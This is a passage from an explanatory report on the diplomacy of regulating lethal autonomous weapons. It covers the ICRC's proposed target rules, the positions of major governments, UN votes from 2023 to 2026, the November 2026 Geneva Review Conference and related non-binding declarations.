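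The restriction on objects would address the ICRC's concern about civilian objects in temporary military use, such as a bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian service before the strike. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but the July version did not. In support of the ban on targeting people, the ICRC also argues that police forces or armed groups might acquire such weapons, which would extend the danger beyond war.

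| Target of a weapon that fires unless an officer objects | Under the ICRC's proposed rules |
|---|---|
| Missile launcher near the bridge | Possible, subject to limits and supervision |
| Milk tanker that carries fuel for launchers | Forbidden, because the tanker is military only through its use |
| Man whom software matches to a profile of a fighter | Forbidden |

If the tanker and the man are lawful targets, a force could still attack them with a weapon whose operator selects each target. The ICRC's rules would therefore require human approval for some targets and allow human monitoring for others. These rules are more precise than a general call for human control, but an enemy could exploit them by moving fuel in milk tankers to avoid autonomous weapons.

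### What the main governments want

The United States opposes a binding treaty. It argues that the law of armed conflict already governs these weapons and that automation can reduce civilian harm. In 2023 it joined Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea in proposing draft articles to the Geneva group. The articles would have prohibited autonomous weapons that are inherently unlawful and listed ways to keep the others within the law, such as limits on targets, duration and area. The proposal was close in substance to the narrow version of the two-tier approach.

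Russia also says existing law is enough. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions and said autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war causes, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law. He also said that taking the subject to another forum would be counterproductive, a position that protects Russia's power to block any agreement in Geneva.

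Since 2018, China has expressed support for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. To qualify, a weapon must operate without human intervention throughout, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapons battery that an officer can switch off falls outside that ban. At the September meeting, China's delegate said he hoped for a mutually acceptable mandate through consensus, but he did not call for a treaty.

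India considers a binding treaty premature and wants the work to stay in Geneva, where military powers take part. It voted against the first General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2023, largely because it feared a parallel process. The Geneva forum works by consensus, so India, like Russia, would keep its veto there. But duplicated talks are also a practical concern for diplomats, who already have ten days of meetings a year on the same text.

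Austria, a leading supporter of a treaty, told the September meeting that humans must always remain in control and that countries need legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches". It regretted the late deletions from the draft but still wanted to use the text as the basis for negotiations. It also warned that another mandate only to discuss the open issues would not settle them.

### Votes in New York

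The UN General Assembly has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023. The resolutions are not binding, but every UN member can vote on them and none has a veto. The table shows the votes in the First Committee, which votes on disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does. The totals in the full Assembly differ somewhat because attendance varies.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | US vote | Main request |
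|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | A report by the secretary-general on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | Consultations in New York, open to all members |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Complete the Geneva draft "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | 163 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Negotiate an instrument |

The 2026 figure comes from an ICRC statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), which gives only the number in favor.

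The resolutions that the United States voted for in 2023 and 2024 did not start treaty negotiations, and the Biden administration wanted the Geneva group to remain the main forum. By the vote in November 2025, the UN General Assembly text now looked ahead to negotiations, and the Trump administration had taken office. Six weeks before that vote, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized control and global governance of AI by international bodies. His general statement is consistent with the US vote, though he did not give it as an explanation.

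The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called for a ban since 2018. In 2023 he asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. It would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and can't comply with the law of armed conflict, and it would regulate all others. A battery with an attentive monitor has human oversight, so it would probably be among the weapons he wants to regulate. He and the ICRC's president repeated their appeal on 25 August 2026 and described the November conference as the clearest path to negotiations.

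### The Review Conference of November 2026

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it open negotiations on a set of rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

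Procedural matters took up much of the week, and Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings. On Friday evening, when the talks were due to end, negotiators were considering a non-binding deal, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). They argued over a few words through the night and finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday.

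Under the agreement, the expert group will "elaborate" an instrument over two years and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said states would decide at the end whether the text would be binding, non-binding or a mixture of both, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*.

Thöni and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, both called this a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, and Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate "watered-down". It goes further than the old one because the group will now write an instrument instead of elements for one. Nakamitsu expects that to involve intensive negotiation, even though the mandate doesn't use the word. But the parties still decide by consensus, and any government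 that opposed a binding text in 2026 can oppose it again in 2028.

Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the convention. Governments that could not get a full ban in Geneva concluded separate treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia, China and India joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could contain stricter rules on human control, but it wouldn't bind US forces unless the United States accepted it. It could still affect them if US allies joined. A Dutch or Australian officer, for example, might have to reject a target that a US system was set to attack without human approval. Countries may also leave such treaties when the threat grows, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to do with the mine ban in 2025.

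### Declarations and summits

The United States has been more willing to make non-binding promises of restraint. In February 2023 it launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which more than 50 states have endorsed, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Australia, but not China, Russia or India. Under the declaration, states should train personnel to guard against automation bias, test systems throughout their use, and keep the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. These measures don't include human approval of each attack, so a weapon that a person monitors and can switch off could comply.

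A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has lost the support of the United States and China. Both endorsed a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse the document from the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration that affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

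Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarizes one commentator's explanation of why the two countries declined. He thinks the United States prefers rules within its own alliances and wants to preserve ambiguity about autonomous weapons, while China doubts vague principles such as "responsible use". He is interpreting both governments from the outside, though his account of the US position is consistent with the US role in the 2023 declaration.

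Unlike the Geneva draft, these documents also cover software that only advises people. The Geneva group deals with weapons, so its work is of little use if "AI-initiated actions" in the new US targeting doctrine means moving sensors or drafting strike requests. UN members held their first informal exchanges on military AI in general from 15 to 17 June 2026. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) says these exchanges could become a permanent forum, but that the great powers' reluctance would probably make that difficult.

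### Has anyone responded to the US revision?

Almost all of this diplomacy began before anyone outside the US government knew about the April 2026 targeting publication. The 42 states made their statement nine months before Bloomberg reported on the revision in June, and the summit in A Coruña took place two months before the US military approved it.

Delegates could have raised it at the September and November meetings, which came afterwards. The ICRC's August paper doesn't mention it, and the Russian, British, Austrian and Chinese delegates didn't mention it when they discussed the expert group's report in September. The United States tried to weaken the draft that month, which is consistent with the Pentagon expecting to need more autonomy, but also with the position the United States had held in Geneva for years.
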